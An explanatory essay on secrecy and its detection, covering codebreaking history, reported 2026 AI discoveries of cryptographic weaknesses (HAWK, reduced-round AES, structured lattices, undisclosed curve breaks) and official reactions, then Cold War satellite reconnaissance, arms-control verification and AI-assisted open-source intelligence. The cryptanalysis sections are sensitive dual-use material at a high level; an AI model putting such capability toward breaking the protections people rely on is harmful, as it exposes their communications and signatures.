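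Learning systems succeed by exploiting regularities, which are plentiful in language, molecules and delivery routes. Designers of ciphers such as AES try to remove every regularity an attacker could use. AI could therefore become extremely good at most useful problems while making no progress on problems that people have deliberately made hard.

Public-key encryption is more exposed because it relies on a special mathematical structure to let strangers communicate, and an attacker may be able to exploit that structure, as Shor's algorithm does. A system that is good at finding proofs may also be good at finding such attacks. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer standards meant to resist quantum computers.

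Optiland could survive the loss of particular schemes if users could replace them in time, but messages that an adversary had already recorded would still be exposed. Gasarch, commenting on his co-blogger's post, similarly doubts that civilization would cope well with the period of broken cryptography if P = NP itself were true.

The secret-key part of Optiland looks more secure than the public-key part. If Minicrypt's ciphers were the only ones to survive, two allies who had met once to exchange a short key could hide their messages as well as ever, but strangers would have no safe way to agree on a key without meeting.

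### Hiding a message and hiding a capability

Encryption is a fair model for hiding anything that is purely information, such as a weapon's design or the date of an attack. Theory also shows that some hidden behavior in computer programs can be as hard to find as a cipher is to break. But most military capabilities have a physical side. A missile factory takes up land, draws power, receives deliveries and employs people who may talk.

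Physical hiding places are much harder to multiply than possible keys. A state that hides one missile among 20 identical shelters has to build 20 more to double the number of places a rival must search. Making the search a thousand times longer would take 20,000 shelters, while ten extra bits make a key about a thousand times harder to find. The state's work grows about as fast as its rival's, as it does for an RSA user facing Shor's algorithm.

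An attacker also can't tell when a guess at a good cipher's key is nearly right. Even with 127 of an AES key's 128 bits correct, decryption produces gibberish. With physical evidence, doubling helps the observer, because clues accumulate. Suppose an observer puts the odds that a site contains a secret factory at 1 to 1,000, and then finds a clue, such as unusual power use, that is twice as likely if the factory exists. That clue raises the odds only to 1 to 500. Ten such clues, if independent, multiply the original odds by 1,024 and make the factory about as likely as not, and twenty raise the odds to about 1,000 to 1.

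The clues may not be independent, and the hider can interfere with them. If the site looks exactly like an ordinary factory, each clue is equally likely whether or not the site is hiding something, and the observer learns nothing from any number of them. That would be the physical equivalent of a one-time pad, but the hider would have to match an ordinary factory on every sign the observer might check.

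## Who has won the contest between code makers and code breakers so far?

Until the middle of the twentieth century, code breakers usually won. They rarely won by trying every key, and the number of keys had little to do with which ciphers they broke.

| Cipher | Possible keys | How analysts broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple substitution | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Counting letters |
| Vigenère with a ten-letter keyword | 10<sup>14</sup> | Finding where the keyword repeats |
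| German army Enigma | 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | Guessing phrases in the message |
| Soviet one-time pads | As many as there are possible messages | Comparing messages that shared a pad |
| DES | 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> | Trying every key |

Only DES fell to brute force. A simple substitution cipher, the kind in puzzle books, has more than five billion times as many keys as DES, but a patient reader can break it by hand.

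### From counted letters to reused pads

A substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with its own symbol throughout a message. Al-Kindi, a scholar in ninth-century Baghdad, wrote the earliest surviving account of how to break one. About one in eight letters in English text is an E, so the most common symbol in a long message probably stands for E. A few such guesses reveal parts of words, which suggest the remaining letters.

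In 1586 Mary, Queen of Scots, then a prisoner in England, discussed a plot against Elizabeth I in letters written in a cipher, which substituted other characters for letters and used symbols for common words. Thomas Phelippes, who broke codes for Elizabeth's government, read the letters and forged a postscript to one of them in the same cipher, asking for the plotters' names. Mary probably would not have approved the plot in plain writing, so wrongly trusting her cipher did her more harm than having none.

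The Vigenère cipher, which Giovan Battista Bellaso published in 1553, defeats simple letter counts by using several substitutions in turn. A repeated keyword sets how far each letter shifts. With the keyword LEMON, the first letter moves 11 places along the alphabet, the second moves 4, and so on, so an E can become any of five letters. No general method of attack appeared for about three centuries, although many clerks avoided the cipher because it was slow to use.

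Its weakness is that the keyword repeats. LEMON turns THE into ELQ whenever THE lines up with the start of the keyword. If an analyst finds ELQ in two places 30 letters apart, and another repeated group 35 letters apart, the keyword probably has five letters. Every fifth letter of the message then has the same shift, and counting letters works again. Charles Babbage found this method in the 1850s but didn't publish it. Friedrich Kasiski published it in 1863.

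Enigma changed its substitution after every letter, and the sequence of substitutions took too long to repeat for Kasiski's method to work. Its rotors had about a million starting arrangements, and a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters multiplied this by 150 trillion. But Enigma never turned a letter into itself. An analyst who suspected that a message contained a 20-letter phrase, such as the opening of a daily weather report, could slide the phrase along the ciphertext and rule out any position where a letter lined up with itself, which on average removed more than half of the wrong positions.

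The bombe, a machine designed by Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman, then tested the rotor arrangements and discarded those that contradicted the guessed phrase under every plugboard setting. The 150 trillion plugboard settings therefore added much less protection than their number suggests. The analysts also had a head start because Marian Rejewski, a Polish mathematician, had worked out the rotors' wiring in 1932 with the help of documents that a German official sold to French intelligence.

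Soviet diplomats and spies used one-time pads, which no analyst can break if each page is used only once. In 1942, under the pressure of war, the Soviet printers duplicated tens of thousands of pages. American analysts noticed the duplicates in 1943. In a project later named Venona, they worked on the messages until 1980 and read about 3,000 of them at least in part. The messages helped expose Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed on secrets of the atomic bomb. William Weisband, a Soviet agent inside the American code-breaking service, revealed the project to the Soviets in the 1940s. They could then change their ciphers, but they could not protect the messages the Americans had already recorded.

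### Going around the cipher

The US government adopted DES in 1977. Its short key eventually made it insecure, but its design was better than outsiders knew. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how small differences between two messages spread through a cipher. The technique quickly broke several other ciphers but gained little against DES. IBM's designers then revealed that they had known about it in 1974, strengthened DES against it, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academic code breakers had been about 16 years behind without being able to tell.

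Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, unaware that mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked it out a few years earlier. Britain kept the earlier work secret until 1997. The idea solved the old problem of delivering keys. If 1,000 people all want to write to each other privately, they need 499,500 shared keys but only 1,000 public ones.

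By the end of the century, anyone could use ciphers that no known attack could break in practice. Code makers had won the mathematical contest, at least as far as outsiders could see, and attackers mostly looked for ways to read messages without breaking the cipher.

Some code breakers stole keys. Heartbleed, a programming error disclosed in 2014, let an attacker copy pieces of a web server's memory, which sometimes contained the server's secret key. Others tampered with the equipment. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened cipher machines to governments around the world. In 2020 French police put malware on the phones of EncroChat, an encrypted network popular with criminals, and read messages on the phones without having to break the encryption. The operation led to more than 6,500 arrests.

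Observers can also learn a lot from metadata, the record of who contacted whom, when, and from where. Encrypting a message usually doesn't hide its metadata. "We kill people based on metadata," Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014.

### What AI broke in July 2026

AI models also started by finding mistakes in cryptographic software. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers had used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in the mathematics itself.

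The more serious result was an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. A signature proves who sent a message, so an attacker who breaks the scheme can impersonate the sender. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, for schemes that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Mythos found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited. For the smallest version, this cut the expected number of steps needed to find a key from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million.

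The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who managed the project was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and gave little technical direction. Two copies of the model examined the crucial idea, and one rejected it as infeasible before the other made it work. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but remove much of HAWK's advantage over its rivals, which was its small size.

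The other result concerned AES-128, which scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds. Mythos sped up the best attack of its kind on the seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800, mainly by removing a step that required trying 256 possibilities. The work also cost about $100,000. The model's early attempts kept ending with the conclusion that progress was impossible, and a researcher had to tell it several times to look for something new. It then found the attack in about a week, and two researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

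The attack has no practical use because the victim would have to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> messages chosen by the attacker, which would take about a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second. Attacks also get much harder with each added round. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) puts the best earlier published attacks at roughly 2<sup>16</sup> steps for five rounds, 2<sup>40</sup> for six and 2<sup>100</sup> for seven. A several-hundredfold speedup is small compared with those increases, and the full cipher has three more rounds.

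Fluri and colleagues tested five models on 191 real ciphers and related schemes, mostly losing entries from NIST's competitions. A model had to write a program that beat an automatic referee holding the secret key, so a persuasive but wrong argument did not count. The models broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes that already had practical attacks. They also broke 6 to 12 of the 142 that had no practical attacks known to the researchers, although some of these breaks exploited gaps in a scheme's specification.

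Two models independently found a seemingly new attack that recovers the full key of a cipher called SpoC. GLM-5.2 had the lowest score, 32, on the 49 schemes that were already broken. Anyone can download that model, so a good deal of this skill is already public, even if companies restrict their best models. Models' memory of published attacks explains part of such scores, but the researchers found many cases where a model reached the result by a different route.

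### The origin of the NIST curves

In October 2026, AI cleared up an old suspicion about a set of standard elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. The curves used starting numbers, or seeds, that the NSA had supplied without explanation. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) recounts that cryptographers suspected a backdoor, a deliberate weakness known only to the agency. They had good reason to worry, since the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

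Anthropic announced that an internal model had traced the seeds, in under half an hour, to an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from a computer's clock. This makes it much less likely that the NSA chose the curves for a secret weakness, but it doesn't show that the curves are strong, because even an honestly chosen curve is vulnerable if the whole method has a flaw.

### The lattice papers

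NIST's new post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy on graph paper but seems very hard in hundreds of dimensions. Both standards use lattices with extra structure, which keeps the keys short but might help an attacker.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on such lattices, based on work by an internal model. Three support the security of lattice encryption, and the fourth gives a new way for a quantum computer to attack the two standards. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that a panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group saw the results before publication and called the attack "galactic," meaning it is better in theory but needs far too much computation to run. Even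 against the weakest versions of the standards, it would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations. The group found no new attack for ordinary computers and no quantum improvement against lattices with less structure.

That verdict covers only this attack. The group expects researchers to make the attack more efficient but considers it an open question whether they could ever make it practical. Anthropic said that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

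### A weakness the public can't examine

Two days later, the NSA, the national cyber director's office and CISA, the US agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, said in a joint statement that American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use." The agencies did not consider these an "immediate and widespread threat." The same day, the NSA told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's call.

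On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI added that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, so correcting software won't remove them. They don't affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government have named the affected standards or said whether the discoveries weaken them slightly or break them completely.

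The ability to break codes is a hidden capability like any other, and outsiders immediately tried to infer it. The most careful attempt was *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, by the cryptographic engineer Valsorda (2026). The NSA had given operators a list of methods to look for. The list covered the common 256-bit elliptic curves, mostly by exempting only larger curves, but it left out RSA, which the NSA accepted as a stopgap. Valsorda concluded that somebody had probably broken or seriously weakened 256-bit curves. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be a significant threat only if someone had also made great progress in building quantum computers, and the NSA mentioned no such progress.

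This is good detective work, but the list is strong evidence only if sound curves would have led the NSA to write a different one. Garrett (2026) notes in *What do we do with keys?* that the agency usually recommends just one method of each kind, so leaving a method out doesn't mean it is insecure. Matishak and Martin add that none of the listed methods had approval for national security systems anyway.

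People with better connections disagreed too. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected their comments. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, was broken, but he warned that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people do. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought that people were reading too much into the announcements. Bitcoin, whose owners sign transactions with a 256-bit curve, fell to a two-year low that week (Constantin, 2026, *Prince*).

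There is less evidence for the rumors about RSA-2048, the version of RSA with 2,048-bit keys. In late November, people on social media claimed that an AI had found a fast way to factor large numbers. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, found no public evidence of a practical break, and Martin said the claims that RSA had been broken were false. Prince's advice to assume the worst is a precaution, not evidence that RSA is weak. Nobody has published an attack that would let an ordinary computer factor a 2,048-bit number.

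Another clue fits either theory. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a news report that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff to stop using AI on mathematics that might break cryptography. His examples included factoring, where a breakthrough would threaten RSA, and discrete logarithms, the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography.

Anthropic and OpenAI haven't named the weak scheme because doing so would tell attackers where to look, and two companies had already found the same flaws independently. This is an unusual reason for secrecy, since a navy that can track a rival's submarines doesn't want the rival to find a countermeasure, while Anthropic and OpenAI want everyone to adopt one. Their silence means that an organization that can't replace everything at once doesn't know what to replace first.

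Outsiders also cannot tell whether the NSA already knew. Soghoian considers this the most important question, and the history of DES suggests that the agency could keep such knowledge to itself for many years. According to his account of a Reuters report from 6 December, the NSA has already halted the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed that future work require security clearances and give the agency a "first look" at findings. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, writes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. A first look would help the NSA protect American systems, but the agency could also use a weakness against others before they replaced the scheme. Anthropic and OpenAI argue against slowing research because foreign laboratories could make the same discoveries.

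### Why recorded messages are the hard part

A sender chooses a cipher once, but anyone who records the message can keep trying new methods for as long as the contents matter. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone breaks the cipher. The risk of exposure is then about 0.04% for a message that must stay secret for a week and 64% for one that must stay secret for 50 years.

Replacing ciphers slowly makes this worse. If a government's secrets matter for 20 years, replacing its encryption takes 5, and a break comes in 15, a message it sends today will be readable for the last 5 years that it matters. One sent just before the change will be readable for 10. The NSA warned in December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. If Valsorda is right about elliptic curves, those adversaries may be able to read much of it far sooner than they expected, because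 the curves protected most ordinary web connections until recently.

New messages are easier to protect because the sender can switch to a stronger scheme, and many already have. Martin reports that ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, usually in combination with an older method so that an attacker has to break both. If each had a 10% chance of failing independently, the combination would have a 1% chance. The risk may be higher because an AI that can break schemes based on one kind of mathematics may also be good at breaking others. The review group therefore recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics.

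In most cases a signature has to resist forgery only until someone checks it, so an attacker gains little from recording one. But users have to stop accepting old types of signature as well as start using new ones. If a browser still trusts certificates signed with a weak curve, an attacker can forge one and impersonate a website, even if the real site has already moved to ML-DSA.

Until December, the official schedule was slow. An executive order in June gave US agencies until 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange, until 2031 to do the same for signatures, and until 2035 to finish. NIST (2026) now calls for organizations to speed up "aggressively," but says it remains confident in its post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had expected to take several years, plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Soghoian fears that rushing the change will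 cause its own failures, because many organizations will have to replace basic parts of their networks without years of planning and testing.

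## What did reconnaissance satellites reveal, and what did they miss?

A missile base takes many months to build and stays in one place, unlike an encryption key. This let the United States expose a major Cold War bluff in the early 1960s, within about a year of its first successful spy satellite. The satellites showed much less about what the Soviet Union intended to do with its missiles.

### How the missile gap ended

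In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that mass production had begun. Many Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favor. U.S. intelligence agencies could do little to check whether it existed, because foreigners couldn't travel in most of the Soviet Union. The U-2 spy plane had photographed the missile test ranges, but few of the places where the Soviets might deploy missiles.

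The agencies relied on assumptions about Soviet aims instead. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA history of the episode, reprints an account by the journalist Fred Kaplan. According to Kaplan, Air Force analysts first forecast 500 Soviet long-range bombers, roughly the number they thought an attack on the United States would require. CIA analysts then noticed that the bombers' tail numbers ran from 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and so on, which meant the factory was making them in batches of five rather than ten. The agencies dropped the bomber forecast and predicted 500 missiles.

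In an August 1960 estimate in the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies admitted that they had not positively identified any operational launch sites outside the test ranges. They still projected 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963, depending on the agency, and based these numbers partly on what they knew of Soviet strategic ideas.

That same month, a satellite in the secret Corona program returned its film to Earth for the first time. The film provided more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The estimates then changed as follows.

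| Date of estimate | Launchers in 1961 | Air Force's figure | Launchers in mid-1963 | Air Force's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | | 91 | |

(The agencies couldn't agree in August 1960, so that row gives the CIA's own figures, the first of them from CIA briefing notes of May 1961.)

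The Army and Navy came closer, estimating in August 1960 that the Soviets would have about 50 launchers by mid-1961. The Army argued that the failure to find any sites was evidence that there were few. The lower figures also served both services' interests, since a large Soviet missile force would have justified a bigger budget for the Air Force.

In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, called the missile gap a hoax. His word alone was not enough to settle the matter, but satellite photographs from June and July supported it.

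Khrushchev's bluff fooled the Americans for about four years, but he gained little from it. After 1957 the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs, and by 1961 it was well ahead in ICBMs. It announced its superiority that October. A year later Khrushchev was putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba, which many historians think was partly to make up for the weakness the Americans had exposed.

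### Why missiles were easy to count

The first Soviet ICBM weighed about 500,000 pounds and its fuel couldn't stay in the missile for long, so every launcher needed large support facilities. According to the September 1961 estimate in the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, launch sites in the field also closely resembled the ones at the test ranges, so analysts knew what to look for. The Soviets had put their medium-range missiles in woods, which hid them from people on the ground but not from a camera overhead. Most or all of these missiles turned out to use fixed sites too, though the agencies had thought they were mobile.

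Sites took about 18 months or more to build and prepare, so analysts could see most of the 1963 force under construction in 1961. This made the September forecast for mid-1963 much better than the earlier ones. Two years later, the agencies predicted 205 to 235 operational launchers for mid-1964, in another estimate the U.S. State Department has published. The actual number was 209, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

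Showing that missiles weren't there was harder. By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of just over half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and had found five confirmed or possible complexes. Suppose the Soviets had had 160 launchers, close to what the CIA had predicted, in 20 complexes of eight. If each complex had an even chance of being in the covered half, the chance of finding five or fewer would have been about 2%.

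As in Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling model, full coverage favors the searcher, as long as the objects don't move between photographs.

### What the arms treaties could and couldn't count

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the two SALT I agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two sites for shooting down missiles, and the Interim Agreement capped launchers for long-range missiles. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* gives the limits on intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) as 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet.

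Neither agreement provided for inspectors, who might have learned things useful for an attack. Each side would instead check the other by "national technical means," a euphemism mainly for spy satellites. In the text reprinted by the National Academies, both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or use "deliberate concealment measures" that would impede verification, though each could continue its existing construction practices.

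The agreements counted launchers because satellites could see silos but not what was inside them. The Congressional Research Service (1982) warned that if a later treaty limited missiles without removing their silos, a cheater could hide extra missiles in the empty ones.

Warheads were even harder to count. Both sides were developing missiles that could each carry several warheads to separate targets, and a silo looks much the same from above whether its missile carries one warhead or ten. American officials considered a ban on testing these missiles, which release several objects in space. But according to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, American spy satellites also released several objects, because they sent their film home in capsules. The National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, couldn't find a definition that would ban the missile tests and still allow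 the satellites.

The SALT II treaty of 1979 used a counting rule instead. If a side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. Because satellites couldn't see whether a deployed missile carried multiple warheads, the rule relied on missile tests, which each side tracked with other sensors.

Mobile weapons could move between photographs. The Reconnaissance Office calculated that searching built-up areas for mobile ABM launchers might take two more large satellites a year, at a cost of $96 million. Its officers also worried that the Soviets might secretly upgrade antiaircraft missiles to shoot down ballistic missiles, and they thought American negotiators expected too much of the satellites.

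Harris argued in *Breakout*, a RAND draft from the 1970s, that negotiators were tempted to limit whatever they could verify, even when other things mattered more to the military balance. SALT I supports his point. As a NATO paper noted in 1973, its Interim Agreement didn't limit bombers or cruise missiles and, apart from silo size, hardly limited the quality of missiles. Both sides later added thousands of warheads without violating it.

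### Same missiles, opposite conclusions

By the mid-1970s American analysts agreed fairly well on how many missiles the Soviets had but disagreed about their purpose. In 1976 the CIA's director, at the urging of a presidential advisory board, let a group of outsiders review the evidence behind the official estimates. The historian Richard Pipes led this "Team B." Its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), acknowledges that its members were chosen because they took a darker view of the Soviet threat than most intelligence analysts.

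Team B concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. The official analysts saw the same silos, civil defense shelters and new missiles mostly as a way to deter an American attack. Team B accused these analysts of relying too much on "hard" data from satellites and other sensors, and too little on what Soviet leaders wrote and said. It also accused them of "mirror-imaging," or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans would in their place.

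More photographs would not have settled whether the Soviets wanted deterrence or superiority. Suppose a country that wanted only deterrence would build such a force with probability 0.8, and one that wanted superiority would build it with probability 0.9. Even a perfect count of the force should move an analyst who starts out 20% sure that the Soviets want superiority to 22%, and one who starts at 80% to 82%, leaving them almost as far apart as before.

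The Senate Intelligence Committee considered outside review legitimate and some of Team B's criticisms valid, but objected that the team represented only one segment of opinion. The CIA's draft memo *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* rejected as too simple the charge that the agencies had consistently underestimated the Soviets, but agreed that the agencies had put too little work into understanding Soviet motives.

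Team B's method was no more reliable. The team found no evidence that the Soviets could track American submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might have deployed such a system anyway. After the Cold War, John Hines, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull interviewed former Soviet officers and officials for *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995) and concluded that Americans had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far the fear of nuclear war deterred Soviet leaders. This counts against Team B, although former officials have reasons to make their old intentions sound peaceful.

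Garthoff argues that American analysts treated Soviet intentions as fixed, even though those intentions could depend on what the United States did. Unlike a missile silo, which stays the same when photographed, a government's plans may change when it sees how a rival reacts.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO practiced its procedures for launching nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Relations were already tense. The Soviets had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in West Germany. The KGB had been looking since 1981 for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, such as lights burning late in government offices. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that his colleagues reported alarming signs because Moscow expected them to, although they didn't believe in those signs themselves.

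During the exercise, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert and prepared some aircraft for nuclear strikes. American intelligence agencies detected part of this activity, and concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not believed war was imminent. In 1990 the president's intelligence advisory board disagreed. It thought the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger" without realizing it.

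Historians still disagree about whether the danger was real. Nate Jones, in *Able Archer 83* (2016), treats it as real, while Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues from Eastern European archives that Soviet commanders knew they were watching an exercise. The small scale of the alert supports Miles, since leaders who expected an attack within days would presumably have readied far more of their forces. But this evidence can't settle the question, because a government might also keep its preparations small to avoid provoking the attack it feared.

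Leonard Perroots, the general in charge of US Air Force intelligence in Europe, noticed the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American alert level in response. If he had advised raising it, each side's precautions could have looked to the other like preparations for war.

### Capabilities that cameras missed

The evidence so far suggests that better sensors reveal capabilities much more than intentions. The Soviet biological weapons program is a large exception. Shortly after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, the Soviet Union expanded its program under cover of Biopreparat, a civilian drug and vaccine organization. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a plant that grows anthrax for weapons can look like one that makes vaccines.

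In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviets blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

India hid its preparations for a nuclear test even though American satellites had spotted earlier preparations in the Rajasthan desert in 1995. That time, the American ambassador showed Indian officials the photographs, and India didn't go ahead. This was a success for the United States, but it also taught the Indians what the satellites could detect. The Allies had invented cover stories for Ultra to avoid revealing their intelligence capabilities in this way.

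India's nuclear tests in May 1998 took Washington by surprise. Indian engineers had done much of the preparation at night and when no satellites were overhead. They returned heavy equipment to the same spot each morning so that it seemed not to have moved, and scientists visiting the site wore army uniforms.

In this case India's intention was easier to see than its preparations. The Bharatiya Janata Party had campaigned on a promise to add nuclear weapons to India's arsenal, and took office that March. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who reviewed the failure for the CIA, found that American analysts had assumed India's new leaders would act as Americans would. Team B had made the same complaint in 1976 about American analysis of the Soviet Union.

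### The buildup around Ukraine

In spring 2021 Russia massed about 100,000 troops near Ukraine, then withdrew some. It began a second buildup that autumn and had more than 150,000 troops in place by February 2022. By then private companies were selling satellite photographs to newspapers, so the public could see the tanks.

Governments still disagreed about what the troops were for. The United States and Britain warned of an invasion, while France, Germany and Ukraine's leaders were doubtful for much of the winter. France's top general, Thierry Burkhard, said afterward that his country's analysts had expected the toll of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. The spring buildup had ended without a war, which made it easier to see the second as another attempt to apply pressure.

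Besides photographs, the American and British governments reportedly had intercepted communications and human sources that revealed Russia's plans, and American officials made some of this intelligence public in December 2021. A few people may be able to decide on an attack in secret, but the plan can leak once many others have to prepare for it. Some physical signs are also better evidence of intentions than the number of tanks. In January 2022, American officials reported that Russia had moved blood supplies toward the border. A government that is bluffing has less reason to do this, unless it expects its rival to look for that sign.

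Satellite counts show only part of an army's capability, even when the army is in plain view. Many American officials who predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine expected Kyiv to fall within days. They knew roughly how many troops and tanks Russia had, but they overestimated how well it could supply and command them and underestimated how well Ukraine would fight.

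## Is AI-aided analysis ending state and military secrecy?

Open-source intelligence is the analysis of information that anyone can find or buy, such as the photographs of Russian tanks that newspapers published before the invasion of Ukraine. Until the early 2010s, only states had frequent satellite images sharp enough to show details about a meter across, according to Ifri (2026), a French institute of international relations. Private companies now compete to sell such images, and AI can search far more of them than people could.

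### What anyone can see

Radar satellites send out radio pulses and build images from the echoes, so unlike ordinary cameras, they work in the dark and through cloud. Ships and aircraft broadcast their identity and position to avoid collisions, and websites collect these broadcasts. Military crews can stop broadcasting, though a sudden silence may itself be a clue.

Phone data also reveals military activity. In January 2025 Le Monde reported that crew members of French missile submarines had posted their runs around the base on Strava, a fitness app. When several of them stopped posting at the same time and resumed a couple of months later, anyone could work out roughly when a submarine had been on patrol.

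Combining sources often reveals more than any one of them. Just before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California had a radar image of Russian armored vehicles near a road outside Belgorod, close to the Ukrainian border. At about 3:15 a.m. on 24 February, Google Maps showed a traffic jam there. Google was probably detecting the phones of civilians stuck at roadblocks, but the researchers correctly concluded that the invasion was starting, before Russia announced it.

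AI speeds up this kind of work. Researchers at the University of Missouri reported in 2017 that a neural network helped analysts find Chinese anti-aircraft missile sites across about 90,000 square kilometers in 42 minutes. Without it, the search took 60 hours and was no more accurate. Some other programs flag changes between old and new images, such as a new road in a desert. Others match a ship in a photograph with radio broadcasts and social media posts.

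### How outsiders found China's silos

The best-known success of open-source intelligence needed little AI. By early 2021, analysts at the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, had described missile silos being built under large shelters at a Chinese training area. Decker Eveleth, a researcher working with the Middlebury Institute, looked for similar shelters in commercial satellite images of China's northern deserts and found them near the city of Yumen.

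Sharper images showed about 120 nearly identical sites, spaced about three kilometers apart in a grid, along with what looked like cable trenches and underground control centers. Few civilian projects look like that. Other researchers now knew what pattern to search for, and within two months they had found a second field near Hami and a third near Ordos. The US military command responsible for nuclear weapons said the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along, so the governments most concerned probably already knew about the fields.

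The images didn't show whether the silos held missiles. Some analysts suspected that China would move a small number of missiles among many silos, as the United States had once considered doing. The Pentagon later reported that China had loaded about 100 of the roughly 320 silos in the new fields, according to a summary by the Arms Control Association. China may also have made little effort to hide the construction, since silos that a rival can count may help deter that rival.

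### The buildup before the Iran war

AI played a larger part in exposing American forces before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. MizarVision, a Chinese company founded in 2021, uses AI to find and label military equipment in satellite images. According to NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell*, MizarVision published its first large set of images on 20 February. By 27 February its images showed about 11 American F-22 fighters at an Israeli air base. The trade magazine Aviation Week confirmed another image, of over a dozen American planes at a base in Saudi Arabia (Aris, 2026, *China’s high quality commercial satellites images upend the space-based intelligence balance*). Army Recognition reports that American defense intelligence officials believe Iran used the company's data to plan missile and drone strikes.

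Some of the industry's other claims look inflated. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026) describes a second company that published and later deleted what it called a recording of communications between two American stealth bombers. US officials doubted it was real. MizarVision says it tracked the American buildup near Venezuela "months in advance" of the operation that captured President Nicolás Maduro, yet analysts say the operation caught Beijing off guard. Both could be true, because photographs of ships are better evidence of what a military can do than of what it intends to do.

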